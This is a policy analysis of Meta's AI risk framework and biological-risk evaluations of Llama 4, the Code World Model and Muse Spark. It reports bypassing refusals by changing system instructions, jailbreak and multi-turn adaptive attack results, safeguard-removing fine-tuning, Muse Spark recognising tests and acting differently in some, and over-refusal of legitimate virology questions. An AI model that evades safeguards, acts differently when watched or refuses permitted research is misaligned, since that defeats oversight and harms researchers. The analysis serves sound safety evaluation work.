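In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells, assembling DNA and producing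 a type of virus widely used in research. Together, the tasks modelled much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The organisers gave participants goals but no protocols or training on the equipment. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Those in the model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

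The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models made no significant difference to this result or to the success rate on any single task.

The secondary results were more favourable to the models:

- In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% against 62.5%.
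- The model group also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.
- More people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- In an analysis that the researchers added afterwards, models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models did harm, to 2.62.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows a technique that text can only describe. During the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer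 or ask the right follow-up question. That would also explain why the assisted novices in Zhang's study often scored lower than the models alone.

The trial does not prove that models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but so few in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The participants also worked alone, with a laboratory and materials provided. A determined group might use the models more skilfully, but would have to find its own laboratory and materials. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Meta, helped fund the trial. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

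The trial included no Meta models, so it bears on Llama 4 only by comparison. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test. One of them, o3, had scored 44% when SecureBio gave credit only for selecting every correct answer, well above Maverick's 27%, although the two figures may not cover the same questions. If stronger models helped novices at most modestly in the laboratory, Maverick would probably have helped no more. This inference is less secure for people who can retrain the model or who use it years later with better supporting software.

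### Would the scores have triggered closer testing?

The later scores can be set against most of the enabling capabilities that Meta gave as examples in its framework.

| Example of an enabling capability | Outcomes | Closest evidence on Maverick | Did Maverick have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry | CB 1 | 86.4% and 76.5% on WMDP, 69.8% on general graduate-level science | Very probably |
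| PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty | CB 1, CB 2 and CB 3 | About level with experts on three written tests | Plausibly, on paper |
| Reproducing complete laboratory protocols | CB 1 | 15.9% on BioLP-Bench, 46.0% on Meta's protocol test | Doubtful, though neither test asks for a complete protocol |
| Interpreting scientific images | CB 1 | Meta left image tasks out of the 2025 report | Unclear |
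| Using biological design software | CB 2 and CB 3 | Zero on three of five tasks | Probably not without help |

The case for deeper testing is strongest for the CB 1 scenario in which a small group with low or moderate skills gains enough scientific ability to succeed at complex work. Maverick probably had the knowledge that Meta listed for this scenario. Meta also listed the ability to summarise technical material for untrained readers, which general language models do well. A test meant to show that Maverick lacked these capabilities could hardly have succeeded. The natural next step was an uplift study like the one Meta had already run for Llama 3.

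For the other CB 1 scenario, about carrying out difficult laboratory procedures, the framework allowed Meta to rely on the weak protocol scores alone, although a group might include someone able to correct a faulty protocol. For CB 2 and CB 3, the failures with design software are more reassuring, at least for scenarios that depend on such software.

Some of this is hindsight, because SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025, the month Meta released Llama 4, and Meta may not have had it in time. But WMDP, LAB-Bench and BioLP-Bench all came out in 2024. Meta may have used some of them, or better private tests, before the release.

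The scores fall well short of showing that Maverick was a High-risk model. The High threshold required significant uplift towards a threat scenario, which no benchmark of a model working alone can establish. Meta's baseline also included existing AI models. OpenAI's o1, which was already available when Llama 4 came out, had scored 35% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Maverick might have added little or nothing in an uplift study if the control group could use o1. The novices' results on written tests suggest that the difference could have been large if the control group had only the internet.

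A Moderate rating for Llama 4 is therefore plausible, but it depends on evidence that Meta has not published. By 2026 Meta had come to a similar view of such benchmarks, writing in the Muse Spark report that the results were hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows what score would make a real difference to an attacker. It had built new tests around specific obstacles an attacker would face, and ran them on its own model and on three open-weight models from other tests of the field. It identified those three only as A, B and C, so readers cannot attribute any of the results to Maverick.

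## Is it sound to judge an open model against other open models?

Whether Llama 4 Maverick deserved a Moderate rating depends partly on what Meta compared it with, and the 2025 framework allowed comparison with other AI models. This comparison can show whether a new release makes an attack easier than it already is, but not that the models already available are safe. If every developer relies on it, the total danger can also grow greatly even though no single release seems to add much.

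### How the baseline rises

Meta lets the control group in an uplift study use existing AI models as well as books and the internet, so the study measures marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other tools already make possible. Once Meta releases a model, the next control group can use it too and will probably do better. The next model must then help more to produce the same difference between the groups. The same happens whenever another company releases a useful model.

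Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of novice groups can complete a difficult task with only books and the internet. Developers then release five models in turn, and each raises the success rate by 5 percentage points. The developers have all agreed to withhold any model that adds 10 points or more.

| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Rise over existing models | Rise over books and the internet |
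|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Third | 15% | 20% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 20 points |
| Fifth | 25% | 30% | 5 points | 25 points |

If developers count earlier models as part of the baseline, all five models pass, and the success rate rises by 25 points in total. If they always compare with books and the internet, only the first model passes. A single model that raised the rate from 5% to 30% would fail either way, so counting earlier models allows an increase spread over five models that it would block in one.

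A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* also argues that a developer can stay under such a limit by taking smaller steps, without slowing down overall. The number of developers matters too. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%.

Under Meta's framework, a rising baseline could even lead Meta to remove a threshold. If a series of small steps made CB 1 achievable with existing tools, CB 1 would no longer meet the net-new criterion, and Meta could drop it from the list just when the danger had become real.

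### The Code World Model

Meta relied on such a comparison in September 2025, when it released the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model that it rated Moderate. Meta reported no uplift study. Instead, it ran the same automated tests on the new model and on three open-weight models chosen to represent what anyone could already download: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick.

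| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | Range of the three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.0% | 23.8% | 25.7% to 40.7% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 31.2% | 33.2% to 48.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0% | 32.7% | 38.5% to 47.4% |
| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, one right answer | Not given | 69.5% | 71.1% to 76.5% |
| Meta BioProtocol Proxy | Not given | 43.6% | 46.0% to 51.0% |
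| BioLP-Bench | Not given | 17.7% | 12.5% to 25.0% |

Meta concluded from these and similar results that the release was unlikely to "meaningfully increase" chemical and biological risks beyond the "current ecosystem baseline". Meta's statement that the model consistently performed at or below the level of the others is not quite right, because the Code World Model beat both Maverick and Qwen3-Coder on BioLP-Bench, and its confidence interval lay just above Qwen3-Coder's. But it scored below gpt-oss-120b on that test and on every other chemical or biological test for which Meta printed a table of scores, so on those tests it did not exceed the best of the open models Meta had chosen.

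Meta published no biology results when it released Llama 4, but Llama 4 later became part of the baseline for judging another model. When Llama 4 Maverick's scores were eventually published, they were used to show that the other model was unremarkable.

The Code World Model looks weak compared with other open models, but it is about as good as human specialists on three difficult tests of practical biology. Under the framework, the comparison with specialists would be a reason to investigate further.

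### The case for comparing

Suppose an attacker can already download gpt-oss-120b, and the Code World Model is worse at everything the attacker needs. Withholding the Code World Model would then deprive other people of a useful tool without protecting anyone, because the attacker would use gpt-oss-120b instead.

Losing access to open models would harm researchers and people who defend computer systems. Researchers usually need a model's weights to retrain it or study its internal workings. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that this was true of most of the studies it assessed that did either. Researchers who used closed models did little except send prompts and examine the answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how defenders can adapt an open model and run it on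 their own machines to look for software flaws or respond to an attack. The framework comes from Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models with an obvious interest in the argument, but that interest doesn't make the benefits any less real.

Many experts accept the basic method. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be evaluated relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do so little after releasing the weights. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker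 safeguards.

Meta was also sensible to compare the Code World Model only with other open models. An attacker cannot count on keeping access to a closed model, so open models are the fairest measure of what an attacker already has. Meta's framework would have let it include closed models too, some of them much stronger, which would have made the Code World Model look even weaker.

Even so, a weaker model adds no risk only under certain conditions. Besides the one about combining models, Williams and colleagues list two: attackers must know that the more dangerous model exists, and they must be able to switch to it easily. The second matters for the Code World Model because it is much smaller than the models Meta compared it with. A smaller model generally needs less hardware to run and retrain, so some people might be able to use it but not the others. Meta's test scores do not capture that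 difference, though the effect was probably modest here because the smallest of the other three models was also the best at biology.

European transport regulation offers a precedent in GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a principle that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it with the AI industry's use of marginal risk. The two are only partly alike, because the transport standard becomes stricter as the best systems become safer, while the same rule in AI can become looser over time as the best models become more capable. Williams and colleagues add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

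### Small steps and permanent ones

If every developer released only models no more capable than the best one already public, the baseline would hardly rise. In the invented example, each of the five models was slightly better than the last. So risk can build up only if developers allow some improvement, fail to notice it, or ignore the rule.

All three are likely. Meta asked whether its release would "meaningfully" increase risk, which allows an increase that it considers small. The tests are also imprecise. On the three tests with human scores, the margin of error for the Code World Model was about six to eight points in either direction, so a model that was truly a few points better than its rivals could easily appear no better. And a developer that follows the rule strictly still has to compare its next model with whatever less cautious companies have released in the meantime.

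The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a substantial total, even if each looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that a company must not make an open release depend on a comparison with its previous one, calling that "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Williams and colleagues also describe a faster way for risk to grow, in which one company abandons its precautions, the rest follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, and the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone.

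One reply is that society adapts between releases. Tse and colleagues treat the acceptable level of capability as depending partly on a society's defences, such as DNA suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. If those defences improved enough while the five models came out, the final success rate of 30% might pose no more danger than the original 5%. But a developer would need evidence of that improvement, which a comparison between two models doesn't provide.

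Misjudging an open model is more serious because the developer cannot undo the mistake by restricting access later. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* notes that hosting sites can delete their copies, which puts off many casual users, but that a determined person can find the model elsewhere. The model therefore remains part of the baseline, and the error affects later comparisons too.

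### Were the other models safe?

An open model may be available online without having been properly checked. In the RAND study *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four approaches to evaluating such models. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

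Comparisons can also form a chain. Meta judged the Code World Model partly against gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all open-weight models from Chinese companies. DeepSeek had reported no dangerous-capability tests for the original R1. If each developer shows only that its model is close to the previous ones, no developer has to show that any of the models is safe.

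This does not undermine Meta's relative claim. Meta tested all four models on the same questions, so it could show that the Code World Model scored lower than gpt-oss-120b without relying on OpenAI's account of its own model. But a lower score does not by itself justify a Moderate rating. If Maverick and the others already gave significant uplift over books and the internet, a slightly weaker model might also do so and still be rated Moderate.

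Meta could have made a better argument using gpt-oss-120b alone. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* recounts that OpenAI had deliberately retrained its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that even these versions did not reach its High capability threshold. For biology, that threshold requires meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats. The Code World Model scored 17 points lower than gpt-oss-120b in virology and on human pathogens, so Meta could have compared its new model with one whose developer had tried to find its worst case. Comparisons with Maverick and Qwen3-Coder add little to that argument.

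### The missing fine-tuning test

Meta did not try malicious fine-tuning on its own model because, it wrote, its evaluation assumed a malicious user who was "not an expert in large language model development".

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch considered this the best evaluation report Meta had published, but he called that assumption totally wrong for an open-weight model. Anyone with the necessary skill can retrain the model and publish the altered weights, which an attacker then only has to download. Tse and colleagues likewise describe a skilled team removing the safeguards and ordinary users running the result. They say developers need to test a model's worst-case abilities after hostile retraining before releasing it openly, because ordinary tests show only the least that an attacker could get from it.

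Stein-Perlman also conceded that the omission might not change the result. Models generally do not refuse the kinds of questions Meta used, so removing refusals would barely alter the scores. Meta found few refusals in its chemical and biological tests, which supports him on this. Retraining could still add new knowledge, and he was unsure how much that mattered. He suggested it might not, because people could also retrain the open models that already existed.

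That concession is reasonable if retraining improves all the models by about the same amount, but it may not. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data, and Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted hostile retraining much better than models whose developers added safeguards afterwards. If a comparison model had this protection and the Code World Model did not, the Code World Model could be the weaker of the two on release but the stronger after an attacker retrained them. However, Tse and colleagues also report that the gap between a model with its safeguards and one without them grows with size, which is mildly reassuring because the Code World Model has only 32 billion parameters. Retraining both the Code World Model and gpt-oss-120b on the same material would have answered the question better than either argument.

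Meta acknowledged the gap, calling fine-tuning "a valuable direction" that it intended to explore in future evaluations of open models. In the cybersecurity part of the report, it said more firmly that it planned to include fine-tuning results in future reports. The version dated May 2026 still describes these tests as future work.

### Which baseline would be better?

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they mean, and recommends that they do so and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

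A fixed baseline also has a weakness, because it can show that the situation has become dangerous without showing that one developer can do much about it. In the invented example, the developer of the fifth model would find a total rise of 25 points, but withholding that model would prevent only the last 5. At that point, better defences or government action might achieve more than one company's restraint.

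A stricter approach is to set the limit for open models well below the level of human experts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests halfway to that level as an example. On the virology test, that limit would be about 11%, and the Code World Model and all three comparison models scored far above it. The suggestion was not written for this test, and a written exam is a poor basis for such a limit. Still, a safety margin this generous might have ruled out most capable open models by late 2025.

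Tse and colleagues propose keeping the comparison with existing models while periodically reviewing whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold. They also point out that a developer can choose options between full release and none. Z.AI, for example, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Delaying publication preserves some of the benefits of openness while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

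Developers could also report both comparisons. The fifth developer in the example would publish a 5-point rise over existing models and a 25-point rise over books and the internet. The company could use the first figure to decide whether withholding its model would do any good, and everyone else could use the second to see how far the total had risen. Meta had already used an internet-only control group for Llama 3, and in 2026 it changed the framework's baseline.

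## Has any Meta model reached a biological threshold?

Yes, but Meta had rewritten the thresholds first. In April 2026 it gave its Muse Spark model a High rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, the first such rating in its published reports. After adding safeguards, Meta lowered the rating to Moderate and released Muse Spark as a product without releasing its weights.

### How Meta rewrote the thresholds

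Meta dated its new Advanced AI Scaling Framework 7 April 2026, one day before it launched Muse Spark. Meta's accompanying announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". Some parts are more rigorous than the 2025 text, but others are looser.

| Subject | 2025 framework | 2026 framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
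| High rating | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable one | Deployment "could substantially contribute" to any threat scenario | Stricter |
| Action at High | Do not release; bring the risk down to Moderate | Deploy with mitigations that bring the risk down to Moderate or lower | Looser in tone, similar in substance |
| Critical rating | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment | The same, or continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario | Stricter |
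| Action at Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Mixed |
| Access to the model | A core research team at High, a small number of experts at Critical | "Heightened access controls" at both levels | Looser |
| "Net new" outcomes | Nobody can achieve them with existing tools and resources | Nobody can achieve them with existing tools and resources, leaving out general-purpose AI | Stricter |
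| Control group in an uplift study | May use existing AI models | May use existing AI models | Unchanged |
| Testing before an open-weight release | Allow for tools that attackers might add | Also train the model further in the risky subject, to estimate the most it could do | Stricter |
| Public reporting | "Relevant information" | A preparedness report for every frontier release | Stricter |

Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor" in an outcome. A model can be a material factor even when a rival's model would help just as much. For the High rating, this answers the question the Center for AI Policy raised in 2025 about whether the existence of a second such model would exempt the first. It also fixes a gap in the old table, which had no clear rating for a model that enabled a scenario when other models could too.

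Under the 2025 text, staff had to decide that a model gave significant uplift. Because the new text says "could", they can now rate a model High if they are unable to rule out a material contribution. But "material" is no easier to measure than "significant" was, and Meta still sets no score in biology that would settle the question. It does set one for cybersecurity, where a model that solves 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts must go on to harder tests.

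In its change log, Meta describes the new phrase as replacing "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both High and Critical. That overstates the change at High, which already depended on significant uplift. "Uniquely enable" is still one of the two routes to Critical, but Meta deleted the sentence explaining that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", leaving the vaguer phrase "an essential controlling factor".

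A model can also be rated Critical if it is dangerous during development, before any release. For chemical and biological risks, Meta includes theft of the weights and use inside the company. Read literally, this rule could make almost any High model Critical, because a thief would get a copy without filters. Meta did not rate Muse Spark Critical, presumably because it trusted its own security. The line between High and Critical may therefore depend as much on Meta's security as on the model's capabilities.

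The new "net new" criterion fixes a fault, because progress in general-purpose AI can no longer remove an outcome from Meta's list. However, Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, which allows the control group to use existing AI models. The framework doesn't specify which comparison decides whether a contribution is substantial, so the baseline could still rise as the models available to the control group improve.

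Meta also removed the procedure that allowed a model to be reclassified from Critical to High once staff had found another barrier to the catastrophe. This is probably the least noticed improvement in the revision.

#### Is "deploy with mitigations" a retreat?

The change in the required actions looks like the biggest concession. Meta changed "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" and "stop development" to "develop with mitigations" a day before it released a model it had rated High. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that Meta changed the rule so that it could release the model.

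The old rule still left a route to release, though, because Meta had also told staff in 2025 to reduce a High model's risk to Moderate, and it allowed the release of Moderate models. A closed product with strong filters could probably have passed under either version of the rule. But staff now start from a plan to deploy rather than a refusal, and that may affect decisions made under commercial pressure.

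At the Critical level, the 2025 and 2026 frameworks are closer in strictness than their labels suggest. Under the 2025 text, Meta had to keep development paused until it had "identified" adequate mitigations. Under the 2026 text, Meta can continue development only if it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate. The 2026 condition is harder to meet, but the new framework's summary table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". That is a much weaker standard, and a company under pressure could choose to follow it.

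#### Scenarios, coverage and decisions

Meta kept the three chemical and biological outcomes but changed what they cover. CB 2 now includes chemical weapons. In CB 1, Meta dropped the scenario in which a small group learns to carry out difficult laboratory procedures reliably, and added one in which such a group makes an otherwise low-impact attack worse. Llama 4 Maverick's weak protocol scores had been most reassuring about the dropped scenario.

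The new definition of frontier AI would almost certainly have covered Llama 4. It includes any highly capable general-purpose model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier models in a catastrophic risk area, and any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, regardless of its abilities. Meta could no longer exclude a new flagship model on the grounds that it only matched its rivals.

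For each frontier release, Meta now promises to publish its test results, the risk level, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision, with human experts' scores where they exist. It may redact trade secrets and anything the law requires it to withhold, but says it will explain redactions where it safely can. Most of this was missing from the Llama 4 model card.

Meta also named its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk as responsible for the ratings. Weiss reported that the company is accelerating its work on AI under the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang. The executive in charge of building the models therefore also has the final say on whether they are safe enough to deploy. The framework adds an anonymous channel for employees to report breaches and mentions board oversight, but it doesn't require an outside auditor to agree with a rating.

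### Why Meta rated Muse Spark High

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes two kinds of chemical and biological test. The first kind measures scientific ability with both good and harmful uses. On the three SecureBio tests of practical biology, Muse Spark scored 49.7% in virology, 54.4% in molecular biology and 55.7% on human pathogens. It beat the human experts by more than 20 points on each test, whereas Maverick had beaten them by 4 to 14 points.

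Muse Spark also scored 87.3% on the questions it attempted about finding faults in published protocols, and 97.3% on questions about DNA sequences when it could use software. It averaged 46 out of 100 on the five biological design tasks, compared with about 18 for Maverick, 58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's summary, that Muse Spark did at least as well as other models on all but one of these tasks, is generous. On one of the sequence analysis tasks, it scored 60, while the three leading models scored between 80 and 100.

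Meta thought these results showed that Muse Spark had the scientific ability an attacker would need, but not how much it would help in practice. Meta therefore developed a second kind of test with Faculty, a company that had also worked on the design tasks. These tests covered bottlenecks, the steps where a real attempt would otherwise be likely to fail. There were 15 chemical tasks, 16 biological ones and 13 on operations, such as planning and avoiding detection.

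#### How the bottleneck tests worked

Meta ran the tests on an isolated computer cluster because the questions and answers were sensitive. For the same reason, it could not send them to competitors' closed models, so it compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models. Model A was close to the best open-weight model available, and B and C were weaker.

Even a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training refused some questions. The testers changed the standing instructions given to every model until refusals fell to a manageable level, and discarded the remaining refusals. They then sampled up to ten answers per task. Model A marked all the answers, including its own, against a points scheme written by the expert who designed the task. Using one marker keeps the marking consistent, but a model may favour answers that resemble its own.

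An average of at least 50% of the available points counted as "possibly enabling", and at least 70% as "likely enabling". The table shows how many tasks reached the 50% mark.

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 (50%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Operational | 12 of 13 (92%) | 12 of 13 (92%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

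Meta's scorecard and chart both show 50% for Muse Spark's biological result, but the text gives 53%. The 53% cannot be right for 16 tasks, since eight successes make 50% and nine make 56%. It matches Model A's chemical score, so it is probably a copying error. The error doesn't affect the rating, but it shows how small these tests are, since each biological task is worth about six percentage points.

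#### How much the scores prove

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 70% reduces Muse Spark's biological successes from eight tasks to five. Nobody has shown that scoring 50% or 70% on one of these marking schemes corresponds to real help for an attacker. Meta acknowledged that experts can disagree about how to design and mark the tasks and what score would matter.

The marking schemes listed critical failures, mistakes serious enough to defeat the purpose of an answer. Meta left these out of the published results because the experts disagreed significantly about how to define them. An answer could therefore earn 70% of the points and still contain a mistake that would ruin the attempt, so the scores are hard to compare with success in a laboratory.

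However, the models had no internet access, documents or software, all of which would probably have improved their answers, so Meta described the results as a lower bound. Meta also asked a separate group of chemical and biological security specialists to review some of the tasks and Muse Spark's answers. Their feedback supported the view that the model could lower barriers for attackers if Meta released it without safeguards.

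Several of the chemical tasks used the same format for different substances, so they are not fully independent evidence. Meta's list of chemical and biological tests also includes no uplift study with human participants, although Meta had run one for Llama 3. The results therefore show only what Muse Spark can write and don't measure what a person could do with it.

Meta's summary of the results says that, because the model performed so well, Meta could not "rule out the possibility" that it could contribute substantially to one or more threat scenarios. Elsewhere in the report, Meta writes that the model had demonstrated this capability, but the evidence supports the more cautious wording in the summary. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, a month after Llama 4 came out, when, as a precaution, it treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower chemical and biological threshold.

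The rating is based on CB 1 and CB 2. Meta suspected that Muse Spark might pose similar risks under CB 3, which covers experts developing new biological weapons, but postponed a full assessment until a future deployment required one.

### How safeguards lowered the rating

Meta offers Muse Spark only through its own assistant, Meta AI, so the company controls everything between the user and the model. Meta says that the model and the surrounding system refuse dangerous requests, that other tools detect and deter people who keep trying, and that it monitors users' behaviour over time for worrying patterns. It withheld the details of the last two protections, so outsiders can examine only the refusals.

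On BioTIER, SecureBio's set of 501 prompts on dangerous biology, Meta AI refused 98.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%, GPT-5.4 about 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 60%. When testers disguised the BioTIER prompts with five standard jailbreak methods, Meta AI refused more than 90% with each method. It also refused 99.4% of the prompts in Meta's own chemical weapons test.

These results are far above what Meta requires. The framework's example of an acceptable standard for BioTIER is safe responses to at least 80% of ordinary prompts and 40% of disguised ones. A system could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to 60% of disguised prompts. It is good that Meta published a number, as reviewers had asked it to in 2025, but a much weaker system than the one it built would meet this standard.

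The tests also used fixed methods of attack, while a determined person would change tactics after each refusal. Meta said it would investigate adaptive attacks on its chemical and biological safeguards in future. It had already run adaptive attacks involving harmful requests in general, using another AI model that adjusted its approach over several turns. These attacks succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The result isn't specific to weapons and leaves out Meta AI's additional filters, but it is a reason to treat the 98% as a measure of how the system handles direct questions rather than skilled attackers.

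Strong refusals also hinder legitimate research. SecureBio had marked 63 questions in its virology test as ones a cautious system should refuse. Meta AI refused 86.7% of them, compared with 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 10% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A virologist with an ordinary problem could easily run into the same refusals. Meta said it might offer vetted researchers fuller access.

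Almost none of this protection would remain after an open release, because only the refusal training is part of the weights. That training may protect little by itself. In the bottleneck tests, Meta's testers got usable answers from three open-weight models, with no apparent loss of quality, by changing the standing instructions, which anyone running such a model can do. Retraining can weaken refusals further.

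Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning on Muse Spark because it assumed users would not have access to the weights. That assumption is reasonable for a closed product, but Meta had no such reason to leave out similar testing for Code World Model, whose weights are open. If Meta wanted to publish Muse Spark's weights, the 2026 framework would require it to update the report, train the model further to find the upper limit of its abilities, and test the safeguards against people able to retrain it. It is hard to see how today's refusal training could pass that test, so for an open-weight model, a High rating before safeguards would come close to the old "do not release" rule.

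### Later Muse models and the future of open weights

The next rating came on 3 June 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several copies of the model and spends longer on hard problems. Meta again rated it High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and Moderate after them.

Contemplating scored slightly higher than Muse Spark in virology, at 51.9%, and five points higher on human pathogens, at 60.9%, but slightly lower in molecular biology. Its refusal rate on BioTIER was 95.4%, slightly below Muse Spark's. Meta used a smaller set of tests, without the bottleneck tasks, and kept the earlier High rating. Keeping the rating was sensible because nothing in the results suggested that the new version was less capable, but it means the second rating adds little independent evidence to the first.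 Meta again postponed the full assessment of CB 3.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026. Weiss reported Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under the framework, a minor update inherits the risk level of the model it is based on, while an update that is materially more capable in a risk area needs its own report. Either way, version 1.1 would presumably start from High before safeguards.

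None of this commits Meta to keeping its models closed. The framework still lists open release as an option and sets out how to test for it. But the 2026 text drops Meta's 2025 statement that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", and refers only to the benefits of sharing weights where Meta's own processes allow. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Muse Spark as a pivot away from Meta's open-weight strategy.

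Meta did not attribute the change to biological risk, and it had obvious commercial reasons to keep a competitive model private. Whatever Meta's original motive, the framework would make it difficult to publish a model with Muse Spark's abilities.

### What outsiders have said

There has been little outside assessment of the 2026 text so far. The Future of Life Institute probably based its July 2026 grade of C- on the new version, but the grade covers the whole framework, so it is weak evidence about the biological thresholds in particular.

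Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined Muse Spark itself. According to Meta, Apollo found that the model recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. In its own follow-up, Meta found that recognising a test had some effect on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

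*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the most useful work on what a biological threshold should require, compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but not Meta's. It found that all three companies describe their lower biological threshold in similar terms, as meaningful help for people with limited expertise in making known weapons. Meta's CB 1, combined with "substantially contribute", means much the same. But the similarity is only in the wording, and Anthropic has written that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its version of the threshold.

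Anterola and colleagues looked for a biology test that could serve as a common trigger. It had to be one that models had not already mastered, that more than one company accepted, and that was relevant to the whole course of an attack. No existing test met all three conditions. They treat expert-level virology scores as a precondition for concern, but leading models already have such scores, so the scores can no longer distinguish one model from another.

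Their explanation of why knowledge tests are not enough starts from a simple formula. If an attack has several stages that must all succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage:

*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>k</sub>

Each *p* is the chance of completing a stage, given success at all the earlier ones. In an invented example, four of five stages each have a 50% chance of success, and the fifth, which depends on practical skill, has a 1% chance. The whole attempt succeeds about once in 1,600 tries. If an AI model made two of the easier stages certain, that would rise to once in 400. Raising the hardest stage to 10% instead would take it to once in 160. The hardest stage also has much more room to improve, because the chance of completing an easier stage can at most double.

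The formula is less reassuring when attackers have several routes through a stage, since only one has to work. Anterola and colleagues also warn that better design software and laboratory automation are lowering the practical barriers. They suggest a threshold based on how much a model raises the overall chance of success, for example by a factor of two, with most of the increase coming from the hardest stages. Experts would have to estimate the model's effect at each stage, and nobody has yet published good enough estimates.

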